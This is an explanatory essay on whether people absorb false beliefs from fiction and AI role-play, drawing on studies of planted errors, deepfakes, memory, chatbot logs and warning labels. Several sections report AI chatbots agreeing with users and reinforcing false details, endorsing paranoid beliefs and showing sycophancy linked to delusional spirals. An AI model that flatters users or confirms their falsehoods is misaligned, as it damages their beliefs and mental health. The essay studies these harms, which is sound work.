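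Gendler coined the word "alief" for cases in which people's reactions don't match their beliefs. Visitors to a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon believe that it will hold them, or they would never step onto it, but some are too frightened to move toward the middle. Those visitors *alieve* that they are in danger. An alief is an automatic cluster of associations, typically a representation of something, a feeling about it and a readiness to act. A person can have one without regarding anything as true, even in imagination.

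Gendler's evidence for this includes an experiment by the psychologist Paul Rozin. Participants watched an experimenter pour sugar into two bottles, then chose which bottle to label "sucrose, table sugar" and which to label "not sodium cyanide, not poison". They were reluctant to drink from the cup sweetened with sugar from the "not poison" bottle. The word "cyanide" put them off even though they knew the bottle held sugar and the label correctly described it as not poison. Similarly, a claim in fiction could affect readers who know that it carries no authority. A post on the philosophy blog Aesthetics for Birds assumes that people sometimes alieve the content of the fictions they consume.

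Alief is a good description of someone who avoids dark places after a horror film, but it fits the captain's mistake less well, because the size of an ocean doesn't frighten anyone or make them want to run. Gendler allows for aliefs with no obvious feeling or action, but calling the mistake an alief then adds little to saying that two ideas have become associated in memory. Kwong (2012), in *Resisting Aliefs*, doubts that the concept is needed even for many of Gendler's own examples, and argues that ordinary beliefs and desires can explain them.

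Researchers could tell these states apart by what people do. Suppose an experimenter tells the user that the game is over, gives them a minute to think, and asks them to bet $20 on which ocean is the largest. A user who knows the answer and accepted the captain's claim only within the story should bet on the Pacific. A user who only associates "Atlantic" with "largest ocean" should too, though they might blurt out "Atlantic" first. A user who believes the captain will bet on the Atlantic, infer that the Pacific is smaller, and be surprised by a map. The map should change that user's mind, but an association might still produce the wrong word in hurried answers.

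The test works less well on people who never knew which ocean was largest. They have no right answer to return to, so a bet on the Atlantic may show only that it is their best guess. Their confidence and the odds they would accept would be better evidence of whether they believe it.

### When it is reasonable to believe a story

If people come to believe something they read in fiction, such as a detail about Russian coats in Dostoevsky, they may have good reason to. Philosophers usually assume this, according to Friend's *Narrating the Truth (More or Less)* (2006).

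In *Fiction, Belief and Understanding*, Friend (2023) sets out a general rule, the Reality Assumption, that whatever is true in the real world is also true in a story unless something about the work rules it out. A reader of a vampire novel accepts that vampires exist in the story but still assumes they drink ordinary human blood.

That assumption covers what readers bring into a story. To explain what they learn from it, Friend turns to testimony, meaning what people learn by being told. On a common view, a person has some justification for believing a statement if it was meant to convey information and they have no good reason to doubt it. A novelist who has a character explain how whalers boil blubber may well mean to inform the reader. When a chatbot playing a captain mentions the largest ocean, it is much less clear that anyone means to inform the user.

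Friend (2014), in *Believing in Stories*, is more cautious about fiction in general. Fictional texts usually mix truths with falsehoods, and publishers rarely check them for accuracy, so readers should be careful about what they believe, but Friend concludes from the psychological studies that they are not. Few philosophers have worked on how people learn plain facts from fiction, and Friend names Anna Ichino and Gregory Currie as exceptions. Currie, Ferguson and colleagues (2024) write in *Learning from Fiction* that systematic arguments about whether fiction educates or misleads are fairly recent, and that experiments on the question are newer still.

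A belief doesn't have to be reasonable to be a belief, but the reasons behind it suggest another test. A user who believes the captain because the chatbot is usually right about geography should drop the claim on learning that the chatbot was playing an ignorant man. If the user still writes "the Atlantic" after learning this, trust in the chatbot can't be the explanation.

### Drawing conclusions from an error

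One of Gendler's marks of belief is that people draw conclusions from what they believe, and Butler and colleagues came close to testing this. Their stories contained pairs of references to the real world that a reader could combine to deduce a further fact, and the quiz then asked about that fact. For example, the captain might say that the Atlantic is the largest ocean, and later that the deepest trench lies in the largest ocean. A reader could then deduce that the deepest trench is in the Atlantic, though the captain never says so (it is actually in the Pacific).

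Participants made such deductions and still remembered them at the quiz, whether or not the conclusions were consistent with known facts. The result was the same whether the two references were in consecutive sentences or many sentences apart.

This is a problem for the simplest version of the skeptic's argument, because participants could not have been repeating an answer they had just read. They must have understood the error and reasoned with it. But people also reason about things they are only imagining, as they do when following a detective story. Since both references came from the story, participants could have worked out the conclusion as part of the fiction, then remembered it when they saw the question.

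A stricter test would combine the story's error with something the user already knew. Most people know that Brazil is on the Atlantic, which the captain mistakes for the world's largest ocean. If users who had met him were more likely than other users to say that Brazil borders the world's largest ocean, his mistake would have become part of what they believe about geography.

### How sure people are

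Researchers can also answer the skeptic by asking people how confident they are. In one experiment, 28 undergraduates read the kidnapping story that Gerrig and Prentice had used, in which characters make 16 claims about the real world. Half of the claims were false, such as that frequent tooth brushing leads to gum disease. More than 90% of similar students had known the truth when asked without the story. After seven and a half minutes of puzzles, participants judged statements true or false and rated their confidence from 1 ("random guess") to 5 ("sure of answer"). Another 28 students read an unrelated mystery story first.

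| Claim in the story | Wrong judgments | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| True version | 11% | 4.48 | 3.44 |
| False version | 24% | 4.14 | 3.72 |
| None (unrelated story) | 12% | 4.40 | 3.57 |

The false claims doubled the rate of wrong judgments, but participants were less sure of their wrong judgments than of their right ones. They also became less sure when they were right. So part of the story's effect was to make people doubt what they knew without convincing them of the opposite. Still, an average confidence of 3.72 is well above a random guess, so some of the wrong judgments must have felt fairly secure.

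Participants had to choose "true" or "false", which may have forced some of them to guess. The researchers therefore gave 28 other students the option of answering "unsure". These students chose it only about 7% of the time. They misjudged 19% of the statements after reading the false version and 4% after the true version, so forced guessing can't explain most of the effect.

In a final experiment with 71 people, the researchers told some participants to answer only if they were very certain and otherwise to choose "unsure". This group made fewer errors than people who had no such option (10% versus 16%), but also gave fewer correct answers (74% versus 84%). The instruction did not detectably reduce the influence of the story's false claims. Participants had some doubts about their errors but couldn't use those doubts to tell which answers were wrong.

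Rapp and Withall (2023) review research on confidence and misinformation and likewise conclude that even brief exposure to false information can leave people with confidence that doesn't match what they know. Such confidence is stronger evidence of belief than a wrong quiz answer alone, particularly alongside the earlier finding that readers often think they knew a planted error before the experiment. But people took these tests minutes after reading, so their confidence might have faded by the next day.

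### Two weeks later

Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, tested whether beliefs picked up from fiction last. They translated the kidnapping story into German, moved it to Heidelberg and added a love story to make it read more like literature. Fifty-eight people read one of two versions. Each version contained 16 claims, eight of them false, and the claims that were false in one version were true in the other. Another 23 people read an excerpt from an unrelated novel.

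Half of the participants rated their agreement with statements about the 16 topics shortly after reading, and the other half did so about two weeks later. They used a nine-point scale and also rated how certain they were. Appel and Richter then calculated how much the story's readers differed from those who had read the unrelated novel.

Participants who had read a false claim endorsed the truth less than the comparison group, by 0.34 points shortly after reading and 0.61 points after two weeks. True claims made no reliable difference at either time, probably because participants already believed them. False claims affected people who enjoy effortful thinking no less than they affected others.

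Appel and Richter call this an absolute sleeper effect, which means that a message persuades people more after a delay than it did at first. In a relative sleeper effect, the message's influence fades, but more slowly than in a comparison group. Psychologists usually explain sleeper effects by a "discounting cue", such as a sign that the source is unreliable. At first, people remember both the message and the reason to doubt it. Later they forget the reason, or no longer connect it with the message, and the message becomes more persuasive.

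Appel and Richter suggest that knowing a story is fiction could work as a discounting cue, a reason to doubt what it says. Readers lose this cue as they forget the source, so the story's effect on their beliefs could grow over time. Being absorbed in the story might also help people remember its content but do little to help them remember its source. Under standard theories of persuasion, the effect should instead fade, because lasting changes of mind require thinking hard about a message.

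The result counts strongly against the idea that carry-over only reflects what participants have just read, because they answered two weeks later, in a separate session, when the words were no longer fresh. It doesn't fully rule out that participants gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since they returned to the same researchers and could have guessed that the sessions were connected.

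But the evidence that the effect grew is weaker than the paper's title implies. The statistical test measured the change in the gap between agreement with true claims and agreement with false ones, which widened partly because agreement with the true claims rose slightly. For the false claims alone, the change was 0.27 points between two separate groups of 29 people. A rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that this difference could well be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that the effect lasted two weeks than that it grew.

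Shortly after reading the story, participants were less certain about topics it had described falsely than about topics it had described accurately. After two weeks the difference had nearly disappeared. Appel and Richter take this as a sign that readers had absorbed the false claims into their general knowledge, but the change over time was not statistically significant.

They also acknowledge that they did not test the discounting explanation, and propose doing so by reminding participants about the story just before the delayed ratings. If people had forgotten where the claims came from, the reminder should shrink the effect. If it made no difference, readers would seem to have believed the claims while knowing their source, like the user who trusts the captain because he is a sailor.

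Finally, a shift of 0.61 on a nine-point scale means that, on average, readers became less sure of a true belief but did not adopt a false one. Some readers may have come to think that exercise is bad for the heart while most were unmoved, or many may have become slightly less sure that it is good. The averages are consistent with both possibilities, and the difference matters a great deal for how people would behave.

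### Longer delays

Appel and Mara (2013) describe fiction's influence as potentially "quite durable", citing the 2007 experiment and later studies by Appel and by Jensen and colleagues. But the broadest review of delayed effects gives little reason to expect that influence to grow over time.

*Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) combined 14 experiments in which people received either a story or a non-narrative message, such as a brochure. Each experiment tested people soon afterwards and again between 1 and 180 days later. Stories were more persuasive by 0.14 standard deviations at the first test and by 0.16 at the later one, and the change between tests could be due to chance. On beliefs alone, stories had no reliable advantage at either test. At the later test, stories known to be fictional had an overall advantage of 0.08, and the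 data were consistent with no advantage.

These figures contradict Appel and Richter less directly than they seem to. If a story and a brochure each lose the same amount of influence over two months, the gap between them stays the same, and Oschatz and Marker think this is roughly what happens. A steady gap therefore can't show whether a story's own effect grows, holds or fades. Nearly all the experiments were also about health, and they compared ways of delivering a persuasive message, whereas the captain's mistake is a passing detail that nobody is trying to promote.

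Four of the 14 studies measured what people did, and in those studies stories had an advantage of 0.15 standard deviations after a delay. So a single story can influence behavior weeks later. But people could have acted differently because the story moved them or made a risk vivid, even if they learned no particular fact from it, true or false.

### From answers to actions

It is very well established that people give wrong answers after reading fiction that contains errors. They are confident in some of these answers, although they tend to be less sure of them than of right answers. There is much less evidence that people form lasting false beliefs. Appel and Richter's experiment is good evidence that false claims from a story can still affect people's judgments after two weeks, but people gave those judgments on a rating scale. None of the experiments on planted errors described here asked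 people to bet on an error or observed whether they acted on one.

Researchers could run such an experiment two weeks after a role-play by inviting users to bet part of their payment on their answers to geography questions, without mentioning the captain. Errors about health matter more but are harder to study, because researchers can't ethically let participants go on believing for months that brushing their teeth causes gum disease. Appel and Richter explained their experiment to participants at the end of the second session, which is good practice but prevented them from tracking the same errors any longer.

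Even a firm belief may never affect what someone does. Few people make decisions that depend on which ocean is larger, so a user could believe a fictional captain's claim about it for years without acting any differently. But if the captain had convinced them that scurvy is contagious, they might avoid someone who has it instead of bringing that person oranges.

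## What studies of AI-generated content show so far

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people pick up false beliefs about the real world from AI fiction or role-play that they know is invented. Such an experiment would need a chatbot that gets some facts wrong in character, users who know they are playing, and a later test of what they believe. Every study of AI-generated content discussed here lacks at least one of these.

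The most direct evidence comes from experiments with deepfakes, which are realistic videos made or altered with AI. In one set of experiments, many viewers accepted a warning that the video was fake. In another, viewers mostly doubted deepfakes of real politicians, though nobody had warned them beforehand. Experiments in which chatbots misled people are less direct, because the participants thought they were discussing facts. Studies of real chatbot conversations are the least direct, because researchers could read what users typed but did not test what they believed.

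### Fake confessions

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments, meaning the researchers published their predictions and methods in advance. In the first two, American participants read a brief introduction to John Carter, an invented local official. They then watched a one-minute video, apparently filmed secretly in a bar, in which he admits to taking a bribe. In the deepfake version, another man's face replaced the actor's. A control group saw the original video with slot-machine noise covering the incriminating words, so they learned almost nothing about whether Carter was guilty.

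Before watching the video, some participants read a specific warning that it had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". Others read a general warning that deepfakes exist, and the rest got no warning. Everyone then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), and explained their answer. The midpoint was labelled "impossible to say", the sensible answer for someone who knows the confession is fake and has no other evidence.

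In the first experiment (175 people), participants who saw the flagged deepfake gave an average rating of 0.87, compared with −0.40 in the control group. They also thought Carter less suitable for public office. In the second experiment (275 people), the average rating was 2.14 for the deepfake without a warning, 0.73 with the general warning and 0.62 with the specific one, compared with −0.29 in the control group. The specific warning therefore reduced the video's effect by a little over 60%.

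For the third experiment, Clark and Lewandowsky recruited 223 people in the UK and used generative AI to make a new video, in which an invented vegan influencer called Amelia Palmer confesses that somebody saw her eating meat. Belief that this had happened averaged 2.00 among people who saw a real version without a warning, and 1.04 among those who saw the deepfake with a warning. All groups in this experiment could hear the confession.

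Some participants did not believe the warning, so these averages include people who took the video for real. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore looked separately at warned participants who watched the deepfake and said afterwards that it was fake. They counted anyone who leaned toward guilty and cited the video's content as a reason as relying on the video.

| Experiment | People who accepted the video was fake | Relied on it to judge guilt | Control group who did so |
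|---|---|---|---|
| 1: bribe | 52 | 53.8% | 12.0% |
| 2: bribe | 47 | 44.7% | 10.4% |
| 3: eating meat | 30 | 50.0% | no control group |

About half of the people who knew the confession was fake still used it as evidence. Most of them can't have been certain, because the average ratings in these three groups were 0.87, 0.43 and 0.67, all below the scale point labelled "maybe yes". The comparison with the control group is also less reliable than a randomized one, because people who accept a warning may differ from people who don't, and the control group includes both.

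It is harder to tell what participants thought the question meant. Carter doesn't exist, so to answer as the researchers intended, participants had to imagine a world in which he is a real official and somebody has faked his confession. Clark and Lewandowsky call this "nested fiction". A participant who lost track of the inner layer might have answered as a film viewer would, calling a character a murderer while knowing that the film is made up. On that reading, "guilty" is a correct answer about the story.

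Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out. They point out that participants discussed the evidence and how far to trust it in their written explanations, and that none expressed uncertainty about the layers. That is somewhat reassuring, although a person who had misread the question might not have felt uncertain.

Even if participants understood the question perfectly, they knew Carter only from a short introduction and the video. The experiments are therefore more relevant to role-play about a subject the user has never heard of than to role-play that contradicts something the user already knows.

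### Deepfakes of real politicians

Studies that use a real person avoid the nested fiction, because viewers can answer questions about somebody who exists. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes one such study, in which Michael Hameleers and colleagues surveyed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands three times within a week in 2021. In the American deepfake, the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi appeared to sympathize with the people who had stormed the Capitol. In the Dutch one, Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, appeared to give an extreme speech against immigrants.

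Participants in both countries found the deepfakes far less believable than genuine speeches, but still thought worse of the politicians after watching them. The drop was largest among people who had supported the politicians. Americans who saw the video twice thought even less of Pelosi, but did not find its claims any more believable. A fact-check shown straight after the video made people believe it less, but did not improve their opinion of the politicians. Most of the drop in opinion had faded on its own by the end of the week.

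The deepfakes changed how people felt about Pelosi and Buma, but not what they thought about the issues. American participants, for example, did not become more favorable to the Capitol riot. This seems closer to what Gendler calls an alief than to a false belief, since someone can feel uneasy about a politician after seeing her say something awful and still know that she never said it. There is no sign in the study that viewers came to believe a factual claim from the deepfakes.

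The study also didn't test known fiction. Some participants read general tips on spotting fabricated news, but nobody told them beforehand that this video was fake. An average rating can't show whether the people who lowered their opinion of Pelosi had recognized the video as fake. Some of the drop could come from a minority who were fooled.

Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, found in an experiment with 2,085 people that fake videos of a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal seriously damaged an innocent politician's reputation. It made no difference whether the videos were made with AI or ordinary editing. Text-only fakes did not cause this damage, which is a reason not to apply the deepfake results directly to chatbots, where most role-play is written. Dan also found that journalists' fact-checks could reduce the harm, a more encouraging result than that of Hameleers and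 colleagues.

These findings matter most for role-play with AI versions of real people. A user who spends an evening arguing with a cruel and stupid Napoleon may like the real Napoleon less afterwards, even if they know that every line was invented. Researchers could test this fairly easily by asking users their opinion of the historical figure before the role-play, just after it and a week later.

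### Chatbots that implant false memories

Unlike people watching deepfakes, role-players talk with the AI. The best experiments on how people are misled in conversation with an AI come from an MIT group working with Elizabeth Loftus, a psychologist known for her research on false memories.

In the earlier of two studies, *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. One group then answered 25 yes-or-no questions on a form, five of them misleading. One of these asked about a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot. A second group got the same questions from a chatbot that simply read them out. A third got them from a language-model chatbot that the researchers had told to agree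 with each answer and reinforce it. If a participant said yes to the camera question, this chatbot called the answer correct and added that the camera had probably recorded the vehicle. A control group skipped this stage.

All four groups then answered questions about what they had seen, and again a week later. The table shows the share of the five false details they remembered as real.

| Group | Same day | One week later |
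|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed | 36.4% | 36.8% |

People who talked to the agreeable chatbot had more than three times as many false memories as the control group on the same day. A week later, the gap had narrowed from about 26 percentage points to about 16 because the control group made more mistakes. The chatbot group was still more confident in its false memories than the control group.

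Chan and colleagues used a model that is now old, but greater factual accuracy would not have protected participants, because the chatbot was following instructions to agree with them. Zaragoza and colleagues had found much the same with a human interviewer who confirmed people's invented answers. The chatbot also added details about the nonexistent car, so participants who used it read more misinformation than the others did. Agreement therefore can't explain all of the extra 10 points or so over the scripted chatbot.

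The later study, *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), compared talking with reading, so it is especially relevant to whether role-play is riskier than print. In the experiment, 180 people read a news article. Two groups then read an AI-written summary of it, one honest and one misleading. Two other groups discussed the article with a chatbot, which was honest for one group and misleading for the other, and a fifth group did neither. According to *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026), the articles were about elections in Thailand, drug development and shoplifting in the UK, and the misleading summaries and chatbots mixed false points with true ones.

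Participants then said whether particular points had appeared in the original article. Those who had talked to the misleading chatbot recalled the most false points and the fewest true ones. Pataranutaporn and colleagues write that the misleading summary also increased false memories, but Hedrih reports that this increase could have been due to chance.

This is the best evidence so far that people absorb more errors from a chatbot than from a text, but it comes from only 36 people per group, tested immediately. A conversation may also hold people's attention longer than a summary does, or repeat the same false point several times, so the result doesn't show that conversation itself is the cause. The questions were about what an article had said, and a person can wrongly remember that an article mentioned a rise in shoplifting without having any view on whether shoplifting rose.

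Neither study involved fiction. Chan and colleagues told participants that they were talking to an AI police chatbot about a robbery, and people who discuss a news article with an AI normally expect it to stick to the article. Both groups had a reason to trust the chatbot that the user role-playing with the captain lacks, so these results probably overstate how much a chatbot would mislead people who know it is playing a part. It is hard to say by how much, because labeling a story as fiction made little difference to readers in Green and Brock's experiments. Researchers could find out by repeating the robbery study with a chatbot that participants know is playing an incompetent detective.

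The same group has also found that AI-altered pictures can distort memory. In a study summarized by the MIT Media Lab, people looked at a set of images and later saw altered versions. Those who saw AI-generated videos of AI-edited images had about twice as many false recollections as the control group. The study tested memory of pictures people had actually seen, so its material was even less like a claim made in fiction.

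Chatbots can also change people's beliefs about the world, at least when they argue sincerely. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot argued either for or against it. The researchers measured belief before and after the conversation and later had the chatbot correct every false claim it had made.

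By contrast, in the *X-Files* experiments, a drama about a conspiracy did not make viewers more inclined to believe in conspiracies. Fiction may explain the difference, but so may the chatbot's explicit arguments for one theory, or the fact that the people it talked to were already undecided about that theory. Researchers could test how persuasive the same arguments are when a chatbot makes them while playing a conspiracy theorist in a story.

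### What researchers find in real conversations

Experiments put people in unusual situations for a few minutes. Researchers have also studied users' ordinary conversations with chatbots, sometimes over months.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Among other things, they looked for "reality distortion potential", which means that a conversation could lead the user to form false beliefs about the world. A small AI model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then followed written instructions to rate this potential in the remaining 110,000 or so as none, mild, moderate or severe.

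Researchers found severe potential to promote false beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300. In a typical severe case, the chatbot assured a user that the government really was spying on them. In 0.048% of conversations, the user also seemed to have adopted a false belief, for instance by thanking the chatbot for opening their eyes or by acting on what it had said. The chatbot rarely made up a claim outright, and far more often endorsed something the user already suspected.

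These rates are not evidence that role-play seldom misleads people, because the grading instructions exclude role-play. Under those instructions, "Role-play or fiction does not count" if the user is taking part knowingly, and neither do thought experiments or historical what-if scenarios. The user who talks to the captain therefore does not count, even if they leave the conversation convinced that the Atlantic is the largest ocean.

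The exclusion makes sense for the study's purpose. A chatbot that says "the spirits have chosen you" in a ghost story is doing something quite different from one that says it to a frightened person, and counting both would have made the rate meaningless. But the rule assumes that people who know they are playing can't be misled about reality, and the experiments on printed fiction call that assumption into question.

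Elsewhere in the study, the conversations that the model graded as showing moderate vulnerability included a group of long role-plays about characters in crisis. The users stayed in control of the story and sometimes pointed out that it was fictional, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell how much of it reflected the users' own lives. Two of the users briefly mentioned real distress or said they were using the story to process trauma.

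Sharma and colleagues could probably learn something about carry-over by rerunning the analysis and having the model instead pick out role-plays and list every false claim about the real world in them. This would show how often users encounter such claims, but not how often they believe them, since people rarely mention during a story that they have learned something from it.

### Delusions that began with stories

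A few users have stopped distinguishing fiction from reality altogether. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that using chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Many came through a support group, and journalists referred some of the others.

One user talked with a chatbot about science fiction and came to think they were a character with supernatural powers and that others were watching them. Another wrote screenplays, had the chatbot play a recurring character, and fell in love with the chatbot after it produced love letters. A third wrote stories about the cosmos, asked the chatbot to play a prophet, and eventually identified it with one of the mystical beings in their texts. Moore and colleagues also describe a participant who started by generating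 fiction and came to believe the chatbot was a sentient version of a fictional character.

These cases show that a conversation can start as fiction and end in delusion, but not how often this happens, because everyone in the sample had already come to harm. Moore and colleagues also left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. Many other people presumably talk about science fiction with a chatbot without being harmed, and they would have had no reason to volunteer.

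For the same reason, the cases can't show whether fiction raises the risk of delusions. Going by the summaries, about three of the 19 users, or 16%, started with fiction. That is between the two shares of fiction that Gupta and colleagues found in ChatGPT logs, 7.1% and 34%. Neither share describes a proper comparison group. To find out, researchers would need to follow similar users who do and don't write fiction.

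The cause of the delusions is also unclear from the logs. A person who is becoming unwell may be drawn to stories about hidden powers, so the science fiction may have been an early symptom rather than a cause. Another possible cause is the chatbots' flattery. Moore and colleagues found signs of sycophancy (excessive agreement and praise) in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, used a simulation to show that sycophancy alone could be enough to cause delusional spiraling. Their simulated user starts out undecided between a true claim and a false one, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In each round, she voices an opinion, and is more likely to voice the one she currently finds more probable. The chatbot has two pieces of evidence. An impartial chatbot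 picks one at random and reports it truthfully, while a sycophantic one reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced, even if it has to make something up. She then updates her belief exactly as probability theory requires, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 of these conversations, each 100 rounds long, at each level of sycophancy. With an impartial chatbot, the user almost never became 99% sure of the false claim. With one that was always sycophantic, she did so half the time. Restricting the chatbot to true evidence reduced the problem without removing it, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to mention. Warning the user about sycophancy also helped only partly.

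The simulated user has no mental illness, reasons without error and never engages with fiction. A real spiral that began with science fiction might therefore have happened just as easily if it had begun with physics, as several cases studied by Moore and colleagues did. But a simulation can't establish what went wrong for any actual person. This one also assumes that the user treats every reply as sincere evidence, which someone who regards the conversation as a game has much less reason to do.

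Most of these delusions are not carry-over. The science-fiction user came to believe the story itself, which is more like believing that the captain exists than believing what he says about the ocean. The same logs might contain many small factual errors that users absorbed without harm to their mental health, but Moore and colleagues were not looking for those. Such errors would probably be hard to find, since the team had to revise the instructions for their AI annotator many times to get it to distinguish role-play from what users meant.

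### How many errors might a user pick up?

Without a direct test, only a rough calculation is possible. The following example is an illustration, not an estimate for any real chatbot.

Suppose a user's role-plays contain 200 claims about the real world, and 5% of them, or 10, are false. In the experiment with 72 undergraduates, reading a false claim in a story raised the rate at which participants gave that wrong answer by about 32 percentage points. If the same effect applied here, the user would give about three extra wrong answers (10 × 0.32 = 3.2) on a quiz covering all 200 claims.

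The 5% is an assumption. Error rates for chatbots' answers to factual questions can't simply replace it, because a model may write differently when nobody has asked it for facts. It might invent a plausible date to fit the scene, or deliberately have an ignorant character say something wrong, which also counts as an error. To measure the rate, researchers would have to collect a large sample of role-plays, separate claims about the real world from those about the story, and check each real-world claim.

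The result depends heavily on this unknown number:

| Share of claims that are false | False claims out of 200 | Extra wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 0.6 |
| 5% | 10 | 3.2 |
| 20% | 40 | 12.8 |

The same arithmetic applies to true claims. In the undergraduate experiment, an accurate sentence raised the rate of correct answers by about 21 percentage points. At an error rate of 5%, the other 190 claims would give the user about 40 extra right answers. False claims would have to make up nearly 40% of the total before the extra wrong answers outnumbered the extra right ones. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of role-play, because users already know many of the true things that characters mention. It also treats all facts as equally important, when the harm from one false belief about a medicine could outweigh the benefit of 40 true ones about sailing ships.

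The true number of wrong answers could be higher than three for several reasons. Users choose the subject, and may choose topics they are curious about and can't check from memory. A chatbot may repeat a mistake throughout a long role-play, and Marsh and colleagues found that rereading a story increased its effect. A chatbot may also endorse errors the user brought to the conversation, which the calculation leaves out. If the results of Pataranutaporn and colleagues apply to fiction, people may absorb more from a chatbot than from a printed page.

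It could also be lower, for at least as many reasons. The experimenters chose plausible errors on subjects that many students were unsure about, whereas some of a chatbot's mistakes will be obvious to the user. The students also read only a few short stories and took their quiz within minutes. Someone who plays for weeks meets far more material and will forget much of it. A dragon or a distant planet in the story would probably reduce carry-over, as Horton, Rapp and colleagues found. Users can also stop and ask whether something is true. The number of false beliefs would be lower still, since people don't believe every wrong answer they give.

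## Whether warnings, labels and accuracy prompts work

General warnings are the obvious remedy, but they have failed to reduce the number of errors people pick up from printed stories. They take seconds to read and leave the story unchanged. The remedies that work best make people check claims against their own knowledge as they read, which is a lot to ask of someone who wants to enjoy a story.

### General warnings

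Telling readers that a story may contain errors, without saying where, doesn't stop them from repeating those errors. Dreyer (2013), in *Research Bulletin*, reports that Marsh and Fazio varied when readers received such a warning in the first experiment of *Learning errors from fiction*. In a review of earlier attempts, Rapp, Hinze and colleagues (2013) report in *Reducing reliance on inaccurate information* that the warning failed whether it came before or after reading.

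A warning after the story comes too late to change how people read it. By then they have taken in the captain's remark about the Atlantic, and they would have to think back over every fact he mentioned. A warning before the story fails even though it comes in time for readers to check facts as they read. One explanation is that following the story leaves them too little attention to do so.

In their second experiment, Marsh and Fazio tested whether easier stories would reduce carry-over by leaving readers more attention for finding errors. They warned all the students, then gave some of them stories written at a sixth-grade reading level (for children of about 11) and others stories written at a twelfth-grade level (about 17). The easier stories did not reduce carry-over.

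People also repeat false information after a warning when there is no plot to follow. *Evaluative Mindsets and the Influence of False Information* (Salovich, 2022) describes an experiment, run with Anya Kirsch and David Rapp, in which people read 81 unconnected statements, such as "The largest planet in the solar system is Saturn". The instructions told everyone that some were false. On questions about well-known facts, people who had rated how interesting each statement was gave the wrong answer they had read 15% of the time, compared with 1% when they had read an unrelated statement instead. Since everyone was warned, the experiment can't show whether the warning helped, but it clearly didn't stop people from repeating errors.

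Salovich notes that warnings have sometimes reduced correct answers along with wrong ones. A reader who becomes warier of everything in a story also learns fewer true facts from it.

According to *Trust or distrust?* (2023), a review of research on disinformation, distrust can counteract people's tendency to accept what they are told, but it can also contribute to belief in disinformation. The review suggests that an "evaluative mindset", in which people ask whether each claim is true without assuming the answer, may work better.

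### Labels on AI content

A label such as "AI-generated" requires as little of the reader as a general warning. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test described here, two preregistered experiments with 7,579 Americans in total. Each participant saw a social media post containing an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. Some participants saw no label, and the rest saw one of several. After an unrelated task, they rated how much they believed the post's main claims.

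Labels lowered belief by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. These effects are small, but they are averages over labels with quite different wording. Wittenberg and colleagues distinguish process labels, which describe how someone made the image, from harm labels, which indicate that it could mislead. The table shows how much some of the labels reduced belief compared with no label.

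| What the label conveyed | Experiment | Reduction in belief (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Made using AI | 1 | 0.14 |
| Reviewed by fact-checkers ("False") | 1 | 0.23 |
| Altered, manipulated or fabricated | 1 | 0.27 |
| Digitally altered and could mislead | 2 | 0.28 |
| Made using AI and could mislead | 2 | 0.34 |

In the first experiment, the plain AI label had the smallest effect, although the difference between it and the "False" label could be due to chance. The plain AI label had no detectable effect in either experiment on whether people said they would share, like or comment on the post, or look for more information.

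These posts looked to participants like records of real events, so learning that AI had made the image gave them good reason to doubt that the event had happened. A user who role-plays with the captain already knows that an AI writes his lines, so the label adds no information.

An "AI-generated" label also describes only where a sentence came from, while the user needs to know whether the Atlantic is the largest ocean. Knowing the source helps more with a picture of an event, because the picture is the evidence, than with a sentence about geography, which is true or false whoever wrote it. Like Character.AI's notice about its characters, the label would cover the captain's true remarks as well as his mistake about the Atlantic.

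Wittenberg and colleagues review earlier research on text, which found that people trust news articles less when a label attributes them to AI, even if the articles are true. In one study, people rated headlines labeled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether or not the headlines were true. Participants assumed that AI had made up the whole story.

Suppose again that a user's role-plays contain 190 true claims and 10 false ones, and that a label makes the user reject a tenth of each. The user would avoid one false belief but lose 19 true ones. A label helps people tell true claims from false ones only if it lowers belief in the false ones more, and a label that covers every line equally doesn't show them which claims to doubt.

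### Naming the error

A specific warning avoids this problem by identifying what is wrong. For the captain, it might read "The largest ocean is the Pacific, not the Atlantic." Readers don't have to find the error or know the right answer, and they have no reason to doubt anything else he said.

Some specific warnings identify a fabricated item without correcting any particular claim in it. The flag on the deepfake confessions did this, and it greatly reduced their influence but did not eliminate it. A viewer who rejects a fake confession still has no information about whether the man is guilty, whereas someone who learns that the largest ocean is the Pacific, not the Atlantic, can replace the false belief with the correct answer.

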